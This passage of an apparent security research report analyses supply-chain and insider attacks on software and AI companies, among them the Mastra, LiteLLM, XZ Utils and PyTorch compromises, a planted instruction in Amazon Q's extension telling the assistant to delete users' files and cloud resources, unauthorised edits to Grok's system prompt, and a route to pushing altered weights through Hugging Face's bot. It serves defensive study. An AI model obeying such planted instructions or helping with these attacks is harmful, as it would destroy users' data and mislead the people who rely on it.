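The sources disagree about whose account it was. Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, says it belonged to a former contributor whose access Mastra had never revoked. Corneci relies on npm's publishing history, in which the account released early versions in late 2024 and early 2025 and then became inactive. According to Mastra's own incident report, as relayed in Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, the account belonged to a current employee who received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account, joined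 a call, and clicked a suspicious link during it. Microsoft (2026) identifies the account but does not explain how the attackers took it.

Mastra is more likely to be right about the employee, because it knows who works for it, whereas the registry's history shows only who published. Corneci's evidence may still be accurate. Mastra normally released its packages through an automated pipeline, so an employee's personal account could have kept its publishing rights while unused for a year and a half. In that case, better offboarding would have made no difference, but a regular review of who still needed to publish might have removed those rights before the attackers found the account.

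The Mastra attack closely resembles the axios case. Both involved an approach through a professional network, a call, and an action during the call. Microsoft attributes both attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly pursues cryptocurrency and overlaps with the group other firms call UNC1069. The Hacker News attributes the deception of Saayman to UNC1069. Microsoft expressed high confidence in its Mastra attribution two days after the attack. Corneci had noted the resemblance to the axios case but declined to name anyone.

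The attackers also reused the method of hiding their code in a dependency, but this time they published a clean version first. At 07:05 UTC on 16 June they released easy-day-js, an exact working copy of a popular date library. Eighteen hours later they published a second version with a malicious install script. The poisoned Mastra packages specified the first version or any compatible newer one, as npm packages commonly do. Someone who inspected the version named in the package would have found clean code, but npm installed the malicious version.

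Mastra had several of the right controls, but the attackers bypassed each one. The company required multi-factor login from its maintainers, but its package settings let a publishing token skip that step, an exception Mastra removed after the attack. Its pipeline produced provenance attestations, but npm did not require them, so someone with only a token could publish without any. Mastra did not apply least privilege, and one account could publish every package under its name. The per-library roles in The Update Framework's PyPI prototype are meant to prevent this.

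Provenance helped outsiders notice the attack. Microsoft's analysts saw that the pipeline had published every earlier version of the main package, but a person with an anonymous email address had uploaded this one by hand. Their monitoring recorded the release at 01:28 UTC, within minutes of its publication. Mastra learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC. By 06:57, it had withdrawn or flagged every malicious version it had identified, although for part of that time it could not access some of its own packages.

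The size of the attack is uncertain. Mastra attributes 116 packages to the stolen token, while the security firm Socket counted 141 and another, JFrog, counted 143. Penligent points out that the three were counting different things at different times, such as package versions in the registry or uploads traceable to one token.

### LiteLLM and TanStack: theft without deception

Attackers can also steal a publisher's credentials without deceiving anyone. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws, and used it to steal a token for publishing LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many companies' language models in the same way. The same campaign also hit the companies Telnyx and Checkmarx. Tafani-Dereeper attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and judges with "reasonable confidence" that it was unrelated to the axios attack later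 that month.

Training LiteLLM's maintainers would not have prevented this. Trusted publishing would have removed the long-lived token, and least privilege would have kept it away from the scanner, which needs to read code but not publish it. Security tools are tempting targets because teams run them automatically, often in the same environment as their most valuable secrets.

The May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, got past stronger controls. In this attack, mentioned earlier, a stolen identity token gave malicious packages valid provenance. An automated comparison with earlier releases would have exposed the bad versions of axios and Mastra, but it could have passed the malicious TanStack packages because the publisher's identity was the expected one. The GHAPPIER campaign also involved malicious code with valid provenance.

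Replacing stored tokens with short-lived ones had made theft harder, because the attackers needed access to the machine while a release job ran. They gained that access on a build platform that lacked proper isolation.

OpenAI was again among those affected. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and searched for credentials in the internal code repositories those employees could open. It took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI does not say outright whether the certificates were taken, but it replaced them all and told Mac users to update by 12 June. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with them.

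OpenAI had scheduled its old Mac certificate to be revoked on 8 May, and on 13 May it announced that it was replacing the new one too. After the axios incident, it had begun to introduce a minimum release age and software that checks where new packages come from, but the rollout was unfinished and neither of the two devices had the new settings. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. If so, the minimum release age would probably have blocked it, since a provenance check alone might well have accepted the packages, whose provenance was valid.

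Keeping certificates in code repositories also meant that employees who could read the code could access the certificates. In April, an automated job had access to the exposed certificate, while by May the weakness was how much ordinary staff accounts could open. Replacing a certificate fixes neither problem, but OpenAI reports that it has also hardened how its pipeline handles sensitive credentials.

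### What a second approver or a day's delay would have changed

Junon, Saayman and the Mastra employee each held credentials that could publish without anyone else's consent (k = 1 in the earlier calculation). Because no attacker needed a second person's approval, these cases offer no direct evidence of how well multi-party approval works against a skilled deceiver.

The axios group spent two weeks on a deception designed for Saayman alone. Under two-person approval, they would also have had to deceive DigitalBrainJS or use Saayman's identity to win a colleague's consent. The second way would take less effort and is more worrying, because a busy co-maintainer may simply agree to a routine request from the lead maintainer's real account, and one added dependency is easy to miss. Still, DigitalBrainJS was raising the alarm within 80 minutes of the first bad release, so a second person at the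 project was able to recognise that something was wrong.

The second approval would have to apply to publication. In both the axios and Mastra attacks, the malicious addition was in the package uploaded to npm but not in the project's source code. Reviewers of the repository would not have seen it, and gittuf's thresholds would not have applied, because they govern changes to source code.

The evidence for a minimum release age is stronger, at least for companies that use other people's packages. The malicious versions of chalk and debug were available for about two hours, those of axios for less than three, and those of Mastra for less than six. A company that refused any release less than a day old would have installed none of them. It would not have had to judge whether a package was malicious, and an attacker could not have persuaded it to waive the rule on a video call.

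The objection that nobody would notice an attack if everybody waited seems overstated, because Microsoft found the Mastra attack from the registry's publishing records, which anyone can monitor without installing the package. Attackers could adapt by publishing code that activates only after a week, or by claiming that their release is too urgent to delay. The rule also doesn't help the publisher, whose account has already been stolen.

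### What incident reports leave out

The victims write most of these reports or supply the facts in them. Saayman was unusually frank about an embarrassing mistake, and his account is valuable because it describes the deception step by step. Companies have more reason to be careful. OpenAI has said repeatedly that it "found no evidence" of misuse, but how reassuring that is depends on how complete its logs were. The security firms that fill in the technical detail usually sell products against such attacks, which may affect the lessons they draw but doesn't make their findings wrong.

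Early reports are also unreliable about how the attackers got in, which is the fact that matters most here. For two days, the best explanation of the axios compromise was a recovery code. Corneci's explanation of the Mastra compromise appeared almost immediately and conflicts with the company's. A defender who acted on the first version of either story would have spent money on the wrong control.

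Failed attacks are rarely reported. Mastra linked the approach to its employee with similar attempts that maintainers of other prominent projects had described, so other people evidently received such invitations. Nobody has recorded how many declined the call or grew suspicious during it, so there is no way to estimate how often the deception works. This gap also makes controls look less effective than they are. Every account in these reports that had two-factor login was compromised anyway, but an account that two-factor login protected would not have appeared in them.

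The known cases were also easy to notice. An attacker who publishes more than a hundred poisoned packages in little over an hour will be found the same day. A group that wanted to change one package for one customer would have strong reasons to avoid attention, and its attack might not have been reported yet.

These attackers poisoned libraries and did not alter any model's weights, probably because of their aims. The OpenAI certificates they came near are used to sign applications, not models. The chalk and debug malware targeted cryptocurrency payments and the Mastra malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets, and code that runs on installation is far more useful for such theft than a subtly damaged model. The same methods would work on someone who holds a token for a model registry. But a poisoned package can be detected by what it does on the machines that install it, and analysts caught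 the Mastra release by noticing an added dependency and an unfamiliar publisher. Altered weights might show neither sign, particularly if the usual pipeline had published them.

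## Incident reports: malicious changes that passed approval

In the axios and Mastra attacks, a single account could publish a release without anyone else's approval. Malicious changes have also passed in projects that ask for a second person's approval. The most detailed recent report comes from LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models. After attackers published malicious versions in March 2026, the company rebuilt its release process. In October, attackers used the rebuilt process to publish another malicious version.

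### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM announced its new pipeline on 30 March. The pipeline ran tests in isolated environments and published releases from a separate repository from the one used to check code, which made the release credentials harder to reach. The company also replaced its stored PyPI token with trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run. By October, an authorised engineer normally had to start each release, and an account locked to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it.

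Much of this was a response to the March attack, in which the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded packages directly to PyPI. In October they released a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the pipeline. LiteLLM later wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" it.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work at LiteLLM, trace the attack to a mistake the company had made five months earlier. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds exact times for several of the steps.

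| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposes the master key to an internal system for AI agents. The company removes the file but never revokes the key |
| 10 October | The attackers use the key to enter that system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner |
| 10 October, 22:11 | They start automated jobs that collect two engineers' tokens, and delete the records of those jobs minutes later |
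| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | They override the release repository's protections and point the pipeline at a lookalike source |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | It publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attackers delete the records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
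| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The internal system was an experiment in which AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub. A token from a service account with narrow rights would have been enough, but LiteLLM gave the system the owner's token, with no limits on its scope. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when the actions are made with this kind of token. Anyone who had the experimental system's token could therefore access every repository the company had.

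The attackers now wanted the pipeline to build from their own copy of the code, which they put in a repository whose address differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen. They first proposed the pipeline change through the normal review process, but could not get approval to merge it. Jensen and Wang credit the tight restrictions on who could approve such changes. The attackers then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change themselves.

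The attackers still had to get the release approved. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its usual rule because it was temporarily putting out releases and fixes more often. Any engineer could now start a release and any other engineer could approve it, without the device in the office. The attackers had two engineers' tokens, so they started the release as one and approved it as the other.

Nothing in the company's reports suggests that anyone at LiteLLM reviewed and accepted the malicious change. The attackers impersonated the approvers rather than deceiving them. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, likewise describes attackers using stolen tokens both to push the packages and to approve them. The case is good evidence about what happens to a two-person rule when one intruder can act as both people, but it gives no information about how often an attacker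 could persuade a real second reviewer.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The company has since warned that parts of that post were inaccurate or incomplete, and the controls do not look very independent in Jensen and Wang's account. Both engineers' tokens came from jobs that the attackers ran with the owner's token. This is the shared failure in the earlier k-of-n calculation that yields every approval at once. Jensen and Wang also concede that the attackers could have relaxed or removed the office-device rule. They believe the attackers used two identities mainly to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit logs.

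### How people noticed, and what LiteLLM changed

The attackers had access for eleven days before they published anything. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security firm Socket found the credential-stealing jobs of 10 October only after the release. An alert on those jobs, or on their deletion, would have given the company more than a week to respond.

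Machluf reported the package on 21 October, 26 minutes after it appeared on PyPI and almost an hour before LiteLLM says it knew. It was not yet six in the morning in California, whose time the company uses. The Docker images stayed up for about two and a half hours, partly because colleagues had to wake the people with access to that registry. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the release for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The release stole credentials and loaded further code from elsewhere, using a Python feature that runs code whenever Python starts. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

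A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have blocked 1.107.0, as it would have in the axios and Mastra incidents. Checking the publisher's identity would have helped much less because, as with TanStack, the usual pipeline uploaded the package under its usual identity. A provenance attestation could have revealed the attack if it recorded the source repository as well as the pipeline, and if a program checked the repository's address for an exact match, since a person might well have missed the hyphen.

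LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it could be sure was safe. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, assuming the attackers had them all. On 23 October it replaced the key that signed its Docker images, and a week later it published an explanation of why the March hardening had failed and what it would change.

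By 15 November, LiteLLM had moved from a stored signing key to keyless signing. This would not have stopped the October release, because a hijacked pipeline can obtain a keyless signature as easily as it used the stored key. LiteLLM also moved its regular releases from Saturdays to Tuesday mornings, starting the week of 2 November (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). The attackers had acted during a week of unusually frequent releases, when one more would have attracted little attention. A fixed weekday slot should make an unplanned release easier to spot, and more people are likely to be at work when a planned one goes wrong.

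The company has also opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before the public sees them, and Trail of Bits has examined its code for vulnerabilities. Both measures are useful, but they address bugs in LiteLLM's software and don't change who can approve a release. The changes that bear most directly on the October attack are routine ones, such as revoking tokens and no longer leaving an owner's credentials in an experimental system.

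### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

The LiteLLM attackers used stolen identities to get past approval in eleven days, while the person or group behind the XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years to do so without stealing anything. The XZ case remains the best-documented example of pressure on someone with the power to approve changes.

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools, and most Linux systems include its library. Lasse Collin had maintained it unpaid for years. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed what happened from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch to the project's mailing list. More useful patches followed, and Collin began to accept them.

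In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. A second account, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether anyone still maintained part of the project, and later suggested that Collin pass it on. Neither name seems to have any history outside these exchanges, which is the main reason to suspect that both accounts worked with Tan. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has publicly established who was behind any of the three accounts.

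Collin replied in June that he had not lost interest but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and he reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints continued. By the end of that month Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Tan could add changes to the repository directly. In March 2023 Tan built and published a release for the first time.

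Tan then spent most of another year on ordinary maintenance, with some quiet preparation. Google's OSS-Fuzz service automatically tests open-source code for bugs. Tan became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz reports and got the service to stop testing a feature that the backdoor would later use.

In February 2024 Tan added files that looked like test data but contained hidden code, and published version 5.6.0. Tan put the script that activated the hidden code only in the release archive, which Linux distributions download and build from, and not in the public repository. Tan signed the archive with a key that the project recognised, so the signature verified. On certain systems this created a backdoor in OpenSSH, the remote-login program, that let the holder of one particular private key run commands.

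Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ backdoor while measuring something else. Logins to his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processor time. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then several distributions had put the backdoored version into their testing or fast-moving editions, and accounts including Tan's were asking others to adopt it. The stable versions of Debian and Red Hat's Linux never included it.

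All the visible pressure was on Collin to share his authority. Once he had, Tan could publish releases without anyone else's approval, so Collin never had the chance to approve or refuse the backdoor. XZ shows that patient pressure can win someone release rights, but not that the backdoor would have passed in a project that required two people to approve each release.

The malicious code might still have passed if a second person had had to approve it. That person would have been Collin, who was short of time and had good reason to trust Tan. He would have had to find code hidden in binary test files that nobody reads. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but it would not have stood out, because such archives normally contain generated build files that the repository lacks. A pipeline that built the archive from the public source would have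 made the attack harder, because Tan would have had to commit the activating script where anybody could see it.

In April 2024, two weeks after Freund's discovery, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, jointly warned maintainers about similar approaches. People with little previous involvement had emailed OpenJS asking to become maintainers of one of its projects, supposedly to deal with urgent vulnerabilities. OpenJS gave none of them access. Failed attempts are rarely recorded, and this one targeted an organisation rather than one tired volunteer.

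### Automated accounts that people trusted

In the cases so far, people or attackers posing as them approved the changes. Projects also let automated accounts propose, build and sometimes approve changes. An attacker who controls such an account gains the trust people place in it.

In 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed that an outsider could get around the approval check at PyTorch, the software most developers use to train AI models. Stawinski's *Playing with Fire* (2024) describes the method. GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's proposed change runs on the project's machines, but PyTorch required it only for first-time contributors. Stawinski corrected a typo in a document, and after a maintainer merged the correction, his later proposals ran without approval. Some ran on PyTorch's own servers, which were not reset between jobs, so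 the researchers could stay there and collect credentials from later jobs, including tokens for the project's automated accounts and credentials for the storage from which users download PyTorch.

They published no malicious release and reported the problem to Meta, which created PyTorch, in August 2023. Meta considered it fixed by the time Stawinski described it publicly in January 2024. He advised other projects to require approval for every outside contributor's jobs and to run each one on a machine that exists only for that job.

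HiddenLayer's *Silent Sabotage* (2024) examined a Hugging Face service that converted models from an older PyTorch format to safetensors, which holds only data. Files in the older format can contain code that runs when a program loads them. After each conversion, an official bot submitted the new file to the model's repository as a proposed change, which the owner could accept or decline. The service had to load a model to convert it, and HiddenLayer showed that a specially prepared model could run code inside the service and expose the bot's token. An attacker could then have used the token to send altered weights to any repository on the site under the bot's name.

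Hugging Face's conversion script now loads old files in a restricted mode meant to accept weights and reject other code. The demonstration still matters because a model's owner cannot read the proposed weights and must rely mostly on the sender's name, which in this case would have been the name of the registry's own bot.

In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Users had installed the extension nearly a million times. According to a security bulletin from Amazon Web Services, the configuration of an automated build service contained a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add the malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included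 that code in version 1.84.0.

Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. A bug also limited the harm from the malware in the axios attack. Amazon revoked the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had begun by proposing a change from an account with no existing access. Apparently no one had to review changes in the repository before they were released.

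### How approval failed, and what would have interrupted it

These cases fail at different points, and most controls address only one of them.

| How approval failed | Where it happened | What would have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone earned trust slowly | XZ Utils; PyTorch, on a very small scale | Building releases from public source, and approval for each release or job however familiar the contributor |
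| Hurry weakened the rule or the approver | LiteLLM's relaxed rule; the complaints to Collin | A fast route for urgent fixes that keeps the same approvals |
| The attacker impersonated the approvers | LiteLLM | Approval that needs a physical device, held by a person |
| People or pipelines trusted an automated account | PyTorch; Hugging Face's bot; Amazon Q; LiteLLM's agent system | Narrow, short-lived tokens, and a fresh machine for each job |
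| An administrator could change the rules | LiteLLM | Several people's consent to any change of the rules |

LiteLLM appears in four rows, and some of the controls in those rows would have helped more than others. Revoking the master key in May would have taken almost no effort and prevented the attack. The attackers used the key 136 days after it leaked. With a properly limited token in the agent system, they could have proposed changes but not approved them or turned protections off.

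Keeping the office device would have helped less than it seems, because it protects against someone who has stolen two engineers' tokens, and these attackers also had the owner's. The device rule is worth its inconvenience only if no single account can remove it. gittuf protects the rules for source code in this way. The rule for publishing needs similar protection, and must be kept where the organisation's owner cannot change it alone. PyPI accepted version 1.107.0 because it came from the registered pipeline, and trusted publishing gave PyPI no way to detect that somebody had disabled that pipeline's protections within the previous 91 minutes.

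A simpler safeguard would be to block publishing for a day after any change to the approval rules. LiteLLM's staff would then have had a full working day to notice the attackers' changes. An alert alone might not have been enough, since the attackers changed the rules between 3 and 4 a.m. California time and published half an hour after the last change. The delay would also have applied to LiteLLM's own decision to relax its rule that week. This is another advantage, because companies tend to loosen approval when they are busiest, and a day's wait gives someone time to ask whether the exception is necessary.

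Nothing suggests that the attackers caused LiteLLM's hurry. They had held the owner's token since 10 October and published in the same week that the rule changed. They may have been watching for such a moment, or the timing may have been a coincidence. In the XZ case, the apparent accomplices created the pressure themselves and directed it at a person rather than a rule. Written procedures help with such pressure if they let a maintainer say that the decision is not theirs alone. Collin had no such procedure and nobody to share the decision with.

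Attackers who earn trust slowly are the hardest to guard against, because they behave like good colleagues until the last step. Security keys, token limits and training against fake messages would not have stopped Jia Tan. A one-day minimum release age would also have failed, since the backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks. Stable Linux distributions escaped because they take new versions only after months of testing, but few AI companies could wait that long for their libraries. They have a better chance if they limit what a trusted person can do without review, which works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad change.

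## Incident reports: insiders at AI companies

Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for well over a year before publishing a release, but an AI company may give a new employee comparable access within days. Very few public cases involve insiders who interfered with a model itself. The best known are an intern's alleged sabotage at ByteDance and the unauthorised changes to xAI's chatbot Grok. Most of what is known about both cases comes from the companies themselves.

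### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that a trainee at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had planted malicious code in the machines that trained its models and caused up to $10 million in damage. Fortune (2024) reported that some posts also said the trainee sat in meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance confirmed that an intern had disrupted model training and that it had dismissed him in August. It rejected rumours that it had lost millions of dollars and thousands of processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

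ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleges that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance says the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team, but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) nonetheless describes the sum as unusual for a case against an intern.

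The Haidian District court in Beijing accepted the case, but no judgment has appeared in public reporting. The sabotage is therefore still ByteDance's allegation, although the paper on Sentry cites it as fact.

ByteDance has not explained publicly which control failed. If its account is right, an intern could change code that other people's training jobs depended on, and no reviewer stopped him. The company took between a few weeks and three months to trace the problem to him and dismiss him.

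A manager would not have spotted Tian by looking for poor work. Less than two weeks after news of the lawsuit, a paper on image generation from the same ByteDance department and Peking University won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tian was the first of its five authors, according to Yicai Global. His alleged grievance over resources might have been a more useful warning sign, but many people complain about resources and very few of them damage anything.

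### Changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation to tell a model how to behave. Changing it requires no retraining and leaves the weights unchanged, so checking a signature on the weights won't detect the change. Anyone who can edit the live prompt can, within minutes, change what millions of users read.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company reversed it once users pointed it out. By his account, one well-meaning employee was able to change the product for all users.

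On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised modification early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. By then the company had a review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its statement that the process "was circumvented in this incident". xAI did not name the person, give a motive or describe how they got around the review. Without that last detail, outsiders cannot tell whether an approver was deceived, an administrator overrode the review requirement, or software had never enforced it.

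Users noticed both changes, and noticed the May one within a day because the answers were so strange. A change that made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products could have lasted much longer.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It kept the first promise immediately, and Newsday quoted instructions from the published prompts in its report on the incident. Two months later the company was still publishing them. In July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, journalists could read on GitHub a recently added line encouraging politically incorrect claims.

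The July incident reflects less well on the monitoring. xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, not a rogue employee, and said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours, which is a long time given that a team was monitoring around the clock. Outsiders cannot check whether xAI has kept its promise about review, because internal approvals leave no public trace.

Publishing prompts, like keeping a transparency log, lets outsiders notice changes. But it lacks the enforcement that makes such a log useful against an insider, because the running system doesn't have to use the published text. Someone who edits the live prompt directly can leave the GitHub copy unchanged. To prevent this, the system would have to reject any prompt that did not match an approved and published version.

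### Linwei Ding and the files from Google

Cases of theft have produced much better evidence, because prosecutors have had to set out dates and defend them in court. The most fully documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres that train large models, and was authorised to read confidential documents about the chips and systems inside them.

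The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Ding copied text from internal Google files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. Google's software monitored and logged certain data transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The timeline below follows the indictment, except for the dates of the badge scans, which come from Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*.

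| Date | Event alleged by prosecutors |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading Google files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | He receives emails about a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China, where he joins meetings to raise money for the start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends, at more than 500 files |
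| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google notices |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | A colleague scans Ding's badge at a Google office in the US while Ding is in China |
| 8 December | Ding tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
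| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

Google's logs contained evidence of the first uploads, but the company took more than 19 months to find them, and did so because it heard about the presentation. Google had good reason to search the logs on 8 December, when it already knew that Ding had moved files to a personal account, but it accepted his signed statement. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, after signing the statement. A search of the full history on the day of the interview might have prevented the download.

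Google's system compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where the employee logged in. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the badge scans so that he would seem to be at work while travelling. The indictment does not accuse the colleague of knowing about the theft. Requiring two people's consent rests on the assumption that an insider will struggle to find a helper, but Ding apparently found one by asking for a favour that sounded harmless.

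In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government.

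On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The evidence that survived is consistent with him wanting to start a company with his employer's designs. Documents from Zhisuan described replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform.

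### The recording device at OpenAI

The allegations in the other prominent theft investigation remain unproven. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. The company regularly used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments.

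Kanchwala (2026) summarises the complaint in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September and concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Prosecutors say that cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, and that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. They also say that someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder. According to the complaint, he went into the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar recorder in a bag that held his wallet.

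If the allegations are true, the searches were a warning sign that OpenAI could have seen before the recording began. They would have been hard to act on, because people who arrange meetings make similar searches every day. A search for executives' rooms by someone with no work reason to be there is more suspicious, but a system can distinguish it only if it has a record of each person's duties. Someone without permission evidently got past the physical barrier, but the reports do not establish how.

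The motive is in dispute. Prosecutors cite messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). A job offer is not evidence of spying. His lawyer wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

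Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A judge first kept him in custody as a flight risk, then approved his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. But limits on file access would not have protected the conversations, and a recording of who approves what, and when, would help someone planning to impersonate an approver.

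### Workers hired under false identities

Some insiders get hired by lying about who they are. For several years North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Helpers in the employer's country often receive the company laptop and keep it online at home, so the worker seems to log in from there. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran such a "laptop farm" in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies.

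KnowBe4, which sells security training, reported in July 2024 that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The candidate passed four video interviews and a background check by using a real person's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered to match. When the company laptop arrived, the new hire began loading malware. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert, and the company's staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes later. The company reported no loss of data and said that it gives new employees very little access at first.

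An impostor who did the job competently and loaded nothing suspicious would probably have lasted longer, and someone who wants a salary has every reason to do so. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and, once discovered, demanded money not to release it.

There is less evidence about AI companies specifically. The Justice Department alleged in June 2025 that, over more than two months in early 2024, a participant in one scheme had read export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Okta, which sells login software, studied job interviews linked to North Korean workers and reported in September 2025 that AI companies were a growing target. Those interviews do not show that the workers were hired, and neither source describes a worker who altered a model or gained access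 to a signing key.

Multi-party approval would work less well against such a person, because the company would have made them a genuine approver. Two people hired through the same scheme could defeat it by approving each other's changes, and every record would show two employees following the rule from their own accounts. Companies can make this harder by meeting staff in person before granting them release rights, which takes little effort when only a few people need those rights.

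### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Outsiders can also buy access from people who took their jobs honestly. In the best-documented recent example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid a small group of overseas support contractors and employees to copy customers' details from its internal tools. The details included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords. Coinbase told regulators that the breach affected 69,461 people and had begun on 26 December 2024.

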